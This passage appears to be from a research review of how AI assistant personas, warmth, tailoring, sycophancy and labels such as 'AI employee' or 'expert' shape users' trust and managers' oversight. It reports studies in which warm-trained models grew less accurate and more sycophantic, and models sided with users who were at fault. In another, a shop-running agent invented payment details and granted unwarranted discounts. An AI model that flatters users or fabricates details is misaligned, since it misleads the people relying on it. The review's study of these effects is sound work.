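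The researchers suggest several explanations, none of which they tested. A neutral assistant may seem cold but competent, which is an advantage when people are trying to judge a budget correctly. Analogies from someone's hobby lengthen the answer without adding anything about floods, and so may dilute the argument. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer than the others, which averaged 98. References to a person's background may also seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from an impersonal one, which would explain why warmth and tailoring worked better together than apart.

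This pattern needs confirmation before anyone designs an agent around it. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for either cue alone, but the observed effects were about 0.15. Estimates tend to be exaggerated when a study finds effects smaller than it could reliably detect. After the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, although their interaction still was.

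The evidence against a large benefit is stronger. Neither warmth nor tailoring is likely to have made the assistant more persuasive by more than about three points on the 100-point scale, when each cue's effect is averaged over the versions with and without the other.

### What the null result on reliance can show

Persuasion changed, but the researchers detected no change in reliance. The assistant argued that the budget was too high, so they counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice. With each assistant, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget switched.

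The experiment could still have missed an effect that mattered. Across the two warm versions, 57 per cent of people switched, the same as across the two neutral ones, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points either way. The estimated effect of tailoring is a fall of 4 points, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 15 to a rise of 8. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 16 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Emojis or analogies are therefore unlikely to have a large effect on people's decisions, but the experiment can't rule out a change of five points, which would matter to a company that handles thousands of claims.

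The rate of switching was high in every group, but the cues could still have raised it, since 43 per cent of those who had approved the budget still approved it afterwards. However, these people had already resisted a series of one-sided arguments, so a compliment might not have been enough to move them. A yes-or-no decision is also a coarse measure, because a shift of a few points in confidence will change it only for people who were close to undecided.

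The experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even without personalization. Of the people who had sided with the experts, 57 per cent switched, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had opposed the budget switched to supporting it. But the assistant spoke last, answered questions and kept inviting people to reconsider. No group read the same counterarguments in a leaflet or heard them from another expert, so people may have switched because of the arguments rather than because they came from an AI. Switching wasn't necessarily over-reliance either, because the researchers wrote the scenario so that neither side was right.

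Neither cue detectably changed trust. This agrees with the trust game in which a sociable chatbot received no more money than a factual one. People who considered the assistant honest and unbiased were somewhat more likely to switch, whereas feeling comfortable with it made no clear difference. People who said they were familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" considered the assistant less honest and unbiased but were more likely to follow it, perhaps because they were confident they could judge its arguments themselves.

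Earlier research on political persuasion also shows why experiments need an untailored assistant for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* describes three experiments in which personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy, and a fourth, with an unpersonalized control group, in which it made no significant difference. A study of 77,000 people also found personalization ineffective, but in another experiment, a personalized GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than human opponents.

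Tailoring the substance of an argument may increase reliance more than tailoring its presentation. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment in which explanations built around users' own criteria for a decision raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. This could benefit users, since someone who chooses hotels by noise level can make better use of an explanation about noise than one about breakfast. But an explanation can address the user's criteria and still be wrong, and agreement rates don't show whether the explanations helped users or misled them.

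### Similarity and familiarity

People generally like others who resemble them, and a language model can imitate almost anyone. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with about 100 people each, to test whether people also prefer an agent that resembles them. Each participant chatted with two versions of a chatbot, knowing that both were AI.

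In the first experiment, GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and a calm one. Participants got on better with the calm version on average, but the more anxious they were, the better they got on with the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30). In the second experiment, extroverts got on better with an extroverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts showed no preference for an introverted one. The researchers suspect that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short text conversation.

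The third experiment was the most direct test. Participants completed a personality questionnaire, then talked with two versions of GPT-4.1, one imitating their own profile and the other its exact opposite. After 24 turns with each, 64 per cent felt closer to the version that matched them, and the average difference was a moderate 0.57 standard deviations.

The researchers measured this closeness with six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation". Two of the six were about how similar or different the chatbot seemed to the participant, so a higher score partly shows that people noticed the imitation. None was about whether participants would believe the chatbot or follow its advice.

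The comparison also mixes similarity with pleasantness. The matching chatbot's messages were one standard deviation more positive than the opposite one's, and clearly less negative. If most people describe themselves as fairly kind and conscientious, their opposites will be unkind and careless, and almost anyone would prefer the matching chatbot. That preference was indeed stronger among agreeable people. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give each participant a chatbot with another participant's profile, which would be just as pleasant on average without being matched to that participant. UX Magazine discloses that OneReach.ai, which sells tools for building AI agents, partly funded the study and that one of the researchers advises the company.

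People may not rely more on an agent that is similar to them, even if similarity makes it more likeable. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment in which language models wrote in participants' sociolect, the variety of language their social group uses. Participants relied on those models less. Perhaps the imitation seemed false, or they expected a good adviser to sound formal.

Familiarity is more closely linked to trust, at least in questionnaires. In a virtual-reality experiment by Fu-Chia Yang, Siqi Guo and Christos Mousas, participants talked about game development with two AI agents that had the same knowledge. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game-development professor they knew, and the other looked generic. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’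 AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*. A few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses or a hairstyle, were enough to make an agent recognisable, and voice cloning helped.

This announcement gives no effect sizes, and it is unclear how much familiarity itself contributed. The participants knew Howard as an expert on the subject they were discussing, so they may have trusted the program because they had good reason to trust him, not because it had proved reliable. Testing an agent that looked like a familiar professor of an unrelated subject, such as French, would show whether a known face is enough. Either explanation would give a company reason for caution, because staff might trust an expense agent with the finance director's voice as much as they trust the director, regardless of the agent's error rate.

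### Memory and user control

*Personalized to Persuade* notes that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude already store facts such as a person's occupation and interests and use them in later answers. Memory can give users a good reason to rely on an agent more. An expense agent that remembers an employee's department will fill in the department field correctly more often, so the employee can sensibly stop checking it. But this knowledge doesn't help the agent read a blurred receipt. If the agent recalls an earlier trip with a remark like "Lisbon again, I see" and the employee then checks receipts less carefully too, the employee is trusting the agent more on a task that memory doesn't improve.

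An experiment could distinguish these effects by comparing three versions of an agent: one with no memory, one that uses its memory without mentioning it, and one that also mentions what it remembers. The first two would differ in the quality of their work, and the last two only in how well the agent seems to know the user. The flood-barrier experiment comes fairly close to testing the second difference, since the tailored assistant openly referred to people's backgrounds. But participants had typed in that information only a few minutes earlier, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an agent that remembers them after a month.

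If users can configure the agent, designers don't have to guess what they want. About a third of the participants in Castiello's final experiment did not prefer the chatbot whose personality matched their own, and no personality trait identified the people who preferred their opposite. UX Magazine argues that designers should therefore let people control an agent's manner instead of inferring it. OpenAI already offers some of this control. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm.

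*From Fixed to Flexible* tested a more elaborate version with 60 people, who used eight sliders to adjust chatbot traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. They could set all the sliders before a conversation and move one at each turn. The conversations were about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and how to lead a difficult team. Participants generally wanted the chatbot to be engaged, helpful and decent in all three, but they set other traits differently depending on the task. They also reported greater trust and saw the chatbot as more humanlike.

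All the participants had the sliders, so the study can't show whether control increased their trust or whether they would have come to trust any capable chatbot after an hour of use. The conversations also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether that trust was warranted. Control could even make matters worse, because a user who turns up subservience to avoid annoying contradictions will get fewer corrections, including ones they need.

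### Training a model to be warm

In the flood-barrier experiment, the researchers held the arguments constant, so warmth could change only how people reacted to them. When a company builds a warm agent, the warmth may also change the answers. If the answers become less accurate, users will accept more errors even if they are as careful as before.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on the rewritten conversations, and compared the errors that the original and warm models made on the same questions.

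| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the rate on plain questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary are larger than this average.

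The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. People who are upset and mistaken probably most need an accurate answer, and they would be worse off with the warm models.

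An increase of this size would matter for delegation. If warmth training had the same average effect on the expense agent, its error rate would rise from 5 to 12.4 per cent of claims. Staff who check every claim and catch 80 per cent of errors would then miss about 25 errors per thousand claims instead of 10. Warmth training may affect expense checking less than it affects answers to a sad person's medical question, so the real effect could be much smaller. But experiments that give every persona the same scripted answers can't detect it.

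Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on these tests might therefore miss the problem.

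In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning didn't generally damage the models. Telling the original models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

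Lujain Ibrahim warned PsyPost against concluding that warmth is bad. For users, she said, the lesson is that warmth "isn't a signal of reliability".

### Is warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the damage comes mostly from the training data. Conversations with ChatGPT are quite different from exam questions, so training on them may make a model worse at exams whatever its tone. To test this, they fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on nearly 16,000 conversations, once with warm replies and once with ChatGPT's original replies, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't used.

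For these models, training on the warm replies reduced factual accuracy no more than training on the original replies did. On tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 points with the original ones.

It is harder to explain why Ibrahim's cold models didn't get worse, since they were trained on the same kind of conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models, with at least 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations and used multiple-choice questions for two of the three tests. Training a model to be direct might also make it more willing to contradict people, so a cold style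 isn't a neutral baseline. Fine-tuning the larger models on unaltered replies would largely settle the question.

Some of Shi's own results suggest that warmth does matter. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73 to 62 per cent. The model had no extra training, so training data can't explain the drop. Telling it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided the loss. With the small Llama model, the warm instruction raised accuracy in mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent but lowered it in medical reasoning from 43 to 22 per cent. Because the effects are so erratic, it is risky to assume that a change of tone is harmless, or to predict its result without testing.

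Shi and colleagues also trained the models on data that resembled the test questions. One version gave warm answers to everything, while the other varied its tone, such as being firm with users who held mistaken opinions and professional about medicine. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared in both. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm version scored lower than the varied one in all three model families: 27 per cent against 42 for Llama, 22 against 51 for Qwen, and 55 against 62 for DeepSeek.

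The study provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models agree with users' mistakes, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer on its test more than 93 per cent of the time before any extra training, which left little room for an increase. Ibrahim's finding that warm models endorse more false beliefs therefore still stands, though it too comes from models that have since been replaced.

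*FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but varied their instructions rather than their training. It used 500 conversations. Some encouraged the model to agree when it shouldn't, and in others the user deserved validation. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight withheld deserved validation in no more than 5.5 per cent of cases. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them then withheld deserved validation significantly more often. About half of these new failures were severe.

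The link between warmth and agreement seems to persist in current models, at least when developers try to control it with a sentence or two of instructions. We don't yet know whether training these models to be warm would make them less accurate. After rewriting its agent's persona, a company should measure the error rate again, using realistic messages in which users are upset or mistaken.

### Advice that takes the user's side

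Sycophancy is a kind of tailoring in which the agent adapts its conclusion to what the user already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common sycophancy is in personal advice and how it affects people.

In the first part of the study, 11 models responded to thousands of questions and statements about personal matters, and they approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51 per cent of cases.

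The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people chatted live with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

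| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.0 and +1.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.5 and −1.0 points | −0.5 points |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its ability 6 to 8 per cent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more inclined to consult it again about similar questions. In the live chat, their belief that they were in the right rose by more than twice as many points as their trust in the AI's ability, so a company that monitored only trust would have missed the larger change.

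Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, about 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but writing an apology for an experiment is easier than actually apologising to someone.

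The first experiment also compared a warm, humanlike style with a neutral, machinelike one. The style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, and replies that took the user's side influenced people even when the style was neutral. But sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm, perhaps because people are quicker to suspect flattery when it comes with affection.

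Labelling the source didn't protect people from sycophancy either. In the second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but sycophancy changed judgements about equally in both groups. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. Some participants described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

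These comparisons don't show how much the sycophantic AI's approval made people want to return to it and how much the other AI's criticism put them off. The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The distinction matters to a company deciding how often its agent should disagree with users.

The experiments also differ in how clear it is that the users were wrong. In the imagined conflicts, forum members had judged them to be in the wrong, so those who accepted the approving reply were probably relying on bad advice. In the live chat, nobody had judged who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor disputes. Some of those participants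 may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them to apologize when they didn't owe an apology.

Sycophancy is also easy to overlook in a workplace, because the usual measures of reliance count only the cases in which the user and the agent disagree. The employee who judged 100 claims was wrong about 24 that the agent judged correctly. If a straightforward agent disagreed with all 24 mistakes and the employee accepted 18 corrections, relative AI reliance would be 75 per cent. If a sycophantic agent saw the employee's verdicts first and went along with half of the mistakes, only 12 disagreements would remain. Accepting 9 of those corrections would also give 75 per cent, but nine more mistakes would go uncorrected than with the straightforward agent.

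## Does calling an agent a tool, an expert or an employee change oversight?

A company can change an agent's title from "expense tool" to "expense expert" or "junior analyst" without changing its manner. A title describes what the agent is for, and it may also suggest who is responsible for its mistakes. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check identical work differently when it comes from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool". On average, they found no significant difference. The label seemed to affect only managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts, who made up 23 per cent of those surveyed.

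### One set of documents, three authors

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in HR and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to find planted errors in up to five documents (job descriptions for HR managers, budget documents for finance managers). They review similar documents at work at least once a quarter, whereas most experiments on reliance use unfamiliar puzzles.

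Everyone saw the same drafts, but the introduction named one of three authors at random:

- **AI tool.** The manager had drafted the documents with a generative AI tool that they had recently started using.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, an AI system, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart.
- **Human employee.** Alex, a person, had drafted them. Alex had also joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the chart.

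The main measure was a score combining the share of planted errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were real errors. Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Almost all did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers added a version in which managers who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leaders and the AI system.

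| Effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" | All managers | No agents on the firm's chart | Agents on the firm's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score (0 to 100) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for a further review, with stakes | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

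None of the effects in the first column is significant at the 5 per cent level. The error detection score averaged 48 with the tool label, and the margin of error for the effect is about four points either way. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a drop of two or three points.

In firms with agents on the chart, the detection score fell from 44 to about 37, and the share of managers requesting review rose from 50 to 72 per cent. The lower score seems more like a result of careless reading than of leniency alone. These managers found fewer errors, and only about 62 per cent of their flags were right, compared with 70 per cent. More lenient reviewers would also flag fewer passages, but their remaining flags should be right at least as often. The estimate for the share of correct flags is less certain than the one for errors found.

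### The extra reviews

Asking for another review was often the right decision. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, counts the rise in review requests as a further drawback because it cancels out the time the agent was supposed to save. But even with the tool label, managers in these firms found only 37 per cent of the errors on average, and the reward scheme made a review the better choice for anyone who found less than half. With the AI-employee label, managers checked the documents less well, but the share whose decision about asking for a review matched their actual performance was about 17 percentage points higher.

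A rough calculation suggests that the extra reviews could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose there are 100 errors, and a second reviewer finds 37 per cent of those the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewer finds 37 errors and half of the managers ask for a second review, which brings the average total to about 49. With the AI-employee label, the first reviewer finds only 30, but 72 per cent of managers ask for a second review, so the average total is the same. The company would need 22 more reviews per hundred managers to catch as many errors. If the second reviewer also thinks of the work as ALEX-3's and finds only 30 per cent of the remaining errors, the total drops to about 45.

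This assumes that managers who miss a lot are no more likely than others to ask for help, and that people would ask as often in an office, where they don't receive tickets for admitting that they did a poor job.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

If researchers compare enough subgroups, they will eventually find an effect in one by chance, so it matters whether Wiles and colleagues planned this comparison. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes, an expected sample of about 790 and the three characteristics the researchers balanced across groups. It doesn't mention organizational charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm that the comparison was planned. The researchers did ask about the charts in the first survey, before anyone had seen a label, so the labels can't have affected the answers.

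The subgroup was also small, with about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label, if its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else. The label's effect on detection was 8.4 points worse in firms with agents on the chart than in other firms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 16.0. For review requests, the difference was 25 points (8 to 42). The differences in responsibility were significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. After a standard correction for testing four outcomes, only the result on review requests would remain significant.

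Even if the effect is real, the charts may not be the reason for it. The labels were assigned at random, but companies chose whether to put agents on their charts. Those that did were larger on average, and their managers in the study were less senior. Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis by company size, by industry and by how often managers used AI, and didn't find the same pattern in any of them. They don't report the same check for seniority.

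A later version of the paper, from July 2026, is subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". According to Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, it still reports a fall of about 16 per cent for the subgroup and almost no change for most managers. Some other accounts are less careful. O'Donnell writes that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors, without mentioning the null result or the subgroup. Boston Consulting Group does the same in its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the research team. The 18 per cent may be the fall in the share of errors found, without adjustment for false alarms. In the March draft, that share fell by about 19 per cent in the subgroup and hardly at all in the full sample. Krass, in *Adding AI to the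 Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, reports that the overall differences were not significant.

Three of the four authors, Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp, work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. On the institute's website, Kropp and colleagues say their experiment found that humanizing AI can erode professional identity and trust. In the March draft, the evidence for this comes from the survey, in which managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate tended to trust the company's future use of AI less. The experiment found no effect on worries about job security. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that the researchers weren't advising companies to keep AI off their charts.

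### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to affect oversight by changing who feels responsible for mistakes. People who draft a document with a tool see the result as their own work, so they check it before signing. If an employee drafts it, the mistakes seem to be the employee's, and the manager has less reason to look for them. Wiles told Human Resources Director that someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet will normally think they made it, but if the office calls the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think Steve did. One manager the researchers interviewed works with an agent called Kevin, and Krass reports that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

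The results for the human employee, Alex, don't fit this explanation. If managers check less because the work is someone else's, they should also have checked Alex's work less than the tool's. Across the whole sample, their detection score was practically the same for both, and they took only about three points less responsibility for Alex's work, which could be chance. In firms with agents on the chart, managers seem to have checked Alex's work slightly better than the tool's (by 5 points) and asked for fewer further reviews (by 14 points), though these estimates are imprecise.

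The idea of "someone else's work" therefore does not fully explain the result. The researchers conclude that an AI employee is a separate category. A manager can train or discipline a person, and expects to answer for that person's work. Nobody can discipline ALEX-3, but its job title still makes it easy for the manager to blame it. In the researchers' terms, this creates a gap between the party that seems responsible and the people who will face the consequences.

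This account fits the pattern, but the statistical support is weaker than it appears. Wiles and colleagues say they can reject the idea that managers oversee AI employees as they oversee people. The analysis behind this claim is the earlier comparison with the tool, rearranged to make the human employee the baseline. It gives exactly the same estimates for the difference between the two kinds of firm, so it adds no independent evidence. It also assumes that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of firm. This assumption probably makes the AI employee look slightly worse against the tool as well, because the good results for the human Alex raise the baseline for both.

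The evidence doesn't support the simpler explanation that managers who already work with AI employees expect them to be good. These managers were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's documents, and they asked for more help with them. Wiles also doubts that they thought highly of the work. She thinks they felt it was already not their job.

The introductions also differed in more than the job title. The manager "used" the tool and had only recently adopted it, whereas ALEX-3 had a name, six months on the team and a place on the chart, and had written the drafts itself. Any of these details could have made managers less careful, although the human Alex also had six months on the team. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by telling some managers in writing that they will answer for ALEX-3's errors. If those managers then checked its drafts as well as others checked the tool's,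 responsibility would be the likely cause. Wiles recommends that every agent have a named human owner, but this experiment didn't test whether that helps.

### An agent introduced as a teammate

Managers in the experiment read a paragraph about ALEX-3 but never used it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that people at a large technology company worked with for up to five months. Its developers gave it its own account and a friendly persona, and more than 20 teams added it to their group chats and shared documents, where it could file bugs, schedule meetings and comment without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. All the teams had the same kind of agent under the same description, so the study can't show what effect the word "teammate" had. The agent's developers also co-wrote the paper, though a separate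 group of researchers designed the study and conducted and analysed the interviews.

Users disagreed about whether the agent was a teammate. One participant said that teammates are human and the agent was not, while another's team called it a teammate and gave it a name and female pronouns. Several compared it to junior staff, such as a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". If users choose their own labels, a company has less control over the agent's role than the experiment might suggest. This could be one reason the assigned label had so little effect on most managers.

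Thinking of the agent as a new employee sometimes made people more careful. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks within the team's own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. Another participant said they had to watch everything it did. People often supervise real newcomers this way and give them more freedom as they prove reliable. ALEX-3, by contrast, already had six months' service and an established position. The agent's seniority may therefore matter more than the title "employee", but no experiment has compared an "AI trainee" with an "AI manager".

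The comparison with a junior colleague can also mislead. A person who can trace an obscure software fault usually knows not to bother a vice-president with routine bugs. This agent could trace such faults, but it tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate bugs. One participant noted that such extremes rarely occur together in people. A manager who gave the agent more freedom after it succeeded at a few technical tasks would be wrongly assuming that it also had good judgment, as a person with those skills usually would.

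Oversight also weakened for a reason that had little to do with the label. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent often reacted first, and colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the request. The participant who described this called it a "bystander effect" and said the agent wasn't helping at all. As in the experiment, people left a job to someone else, but here they did so because of how the agent acted in a shared space, so renaming it a tool would probably not have solved the problem.

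### Experts and novices

The title "expert" describes how good an agent is rather than its position. Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust, Warmth, Competence*, asked people in Germany to imagine their first day as a manager in a toy factory. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read a manual and some staff notes, a deliberately short time. They then watched three videos in which a digital mentor advised them on repairing a robot arm, reconfiguring a production line and making a staffing decision. The mentor introduced itself as either an expert or a novice, and as either a human colleague or an AI. It appeared as a factory worker, an office worker or a physician. At the end of each video, the mentor recommended something with a high risk of failure.

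The mentor dressed as a physician was supposed to look out of place in a factory, but only 15 of the 35 people who saw it recognised it as a physician. Most of the others took it for a factory worker or a food chemist. The researchers dropped this version, which left 68 participants, so the study provides no evidence about whether a medical appearance makes advice more persuasive. Trust did not differ significantly between the mentors dressed as a factory worker and an office worker, or between those presented as human and as AI.

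The expert label accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained, and for about 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to follow the risky advice. People also saw the expert as more competent and warmer. But even people with the expert mentor were only moderately willing to follow the advice, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

This result isn't evidence that an expert label raises reliance on wrong advice. Participants said how much they would like to follow each recommendation, but never had to act on one. Their answers to the three questions were also only weakly related. The consistency score was 0.37, and researchers usually want at least 0.7, so the average may not measure a general tendency to follow the mentor. The study also didn't compare the risky advice with safe or correct advice, and an expert label might have made people more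 willing to follow good advice too.

No one saw a mentor without a label, so the difference may come mostly from the word "novice". Few companies would introduce an agent as a novice. They usually need to know whether people trust an agent more when it is called an "expert" than when it has no title.

Claims about expertise can also distort comparisons between people and machines. Krop and colleagues describe research by Castelo and colleagues in which participants preferred a "qualified person" to an "algorithm", but these options differed in both humanness and qualifications. When Hou and Jung varied the two separately in 2021, the expert label had a strong effect and cancelled out the effect of presenting the adviser as human or machine. If that holds for agents at work, calling an agent a "tax expert" may affect trust more than giving it a humanlike avatar.

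Whether that would be harmful depends on whether the agent deserves the title. If a company uses "tax expert" only for agents that have passed a demanding test on tax questions, people have good reason to follow them more often on tax. But the label doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong, and it may lead them to trust the agent on subjects the test didn't cover. Researchers could measure the harm by comparing how often people give up correct answers for an agent's wrong ones under an expert label, a novice label and no label. The robot-repair study didn't make this comparison, so it remains unknown whether calling an agent an expert makes people accept more of its mistakes.

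## What happens when users hand over whole tasks?

In most experiments on personas, the agent only gives advice. When an employee tells the expense agent to "clear the March claims", it approves, rejects and pays the claims itself and then sends a short report. Researchers have begun to study such delegation by varying the task, the interface or the agent's opinions, but none of the main studies compares personas. The studies do show which of a user's decisions a persona might influence.

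### When the agent acts

A persona effect that is tiny for a single answer can be large for a whole task. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the agent gets 2 per cent of steps wrong, and any error the user misses ruins the result. A user who checks every step and catches 80 per cent of errors leaves 0.4 per cent of steps wrong, so the task fails about 8 per cent of the time. If a reassuring manner lowers the catch rate to 60 per cent, 0.8 per cent of steps remain wrong and the task fails about 15 per cent of the time. For a single answer, the same drop in the catch rate would add only 0.4 percentage points to the failure rate, too little for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

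Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on whether the action can still be undone. Suppose a wrong approval costs £5 of staff time to reverse before Friday's payment run, but after that it can't be reversed and the company loses £100. The agent gets one claim in twenty wrong, and a £2 check catches 80 per cent of errors. If mistakes would come to light before Friday anyway, checking beforehand saves an average of 20p per claim, which is less than the check costs. If they wouldn't, it saves an average of £4 per claim and is worthwhile. A check after the payment run saves nothing.

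The user also sees less of the work. A summary like "37 claims approved, 3 rejected" doesn't show whether the agent converted the currencies correctly. Seeing the work doesn't always help, though. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in analyses that an AI had coded, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

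An agent acting for a user may also have to deal with other people who want something from it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, set some prices below cost and let customers talk it into unwarranted discounts. The paper also cites experiments in which agents negotiated with each other, and consumers who used weaker models could end up systematically worse off. Users would get little warning of a bad deal from their agent's manner towards them, since it can be just as charming after a bad deal as after a good one.

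### What people are willing to hand over

In 2019, Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that four factors determine which tasks people are willing to delegate to AI:

- **Motivation.** Some people want to do a task themselves, because they enjoy it or find it meaningful.
- **Difficulty.** Tasks differ in how much effort and skill they take.
- **Risk.** A mistake may be trivial or serious, and somebody may have to answer for it.
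- **Trust.** The person may or may not believe that the AI can do the task and will do it as they would wish.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this earlier research strongly preferred an AI that assists a human to one with full control. Trust was the factor most strongly correlated with willingness to delegate. A persona is most likely to affect delegation through trust, and perhaps through perceived risk, as with the financial advisers. It won't have much effect on someone who enjoys cooking and doesn't want to delegate it. The correlation doesn't show that raising trust through design would increase delegation, because trust in this framework includes beliefs about what the AI can do, and those beliefs may be accurate.

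Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, using a set of 45 tasks from nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced about 2,600 ratings in total but fewer than 60 per task. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work.

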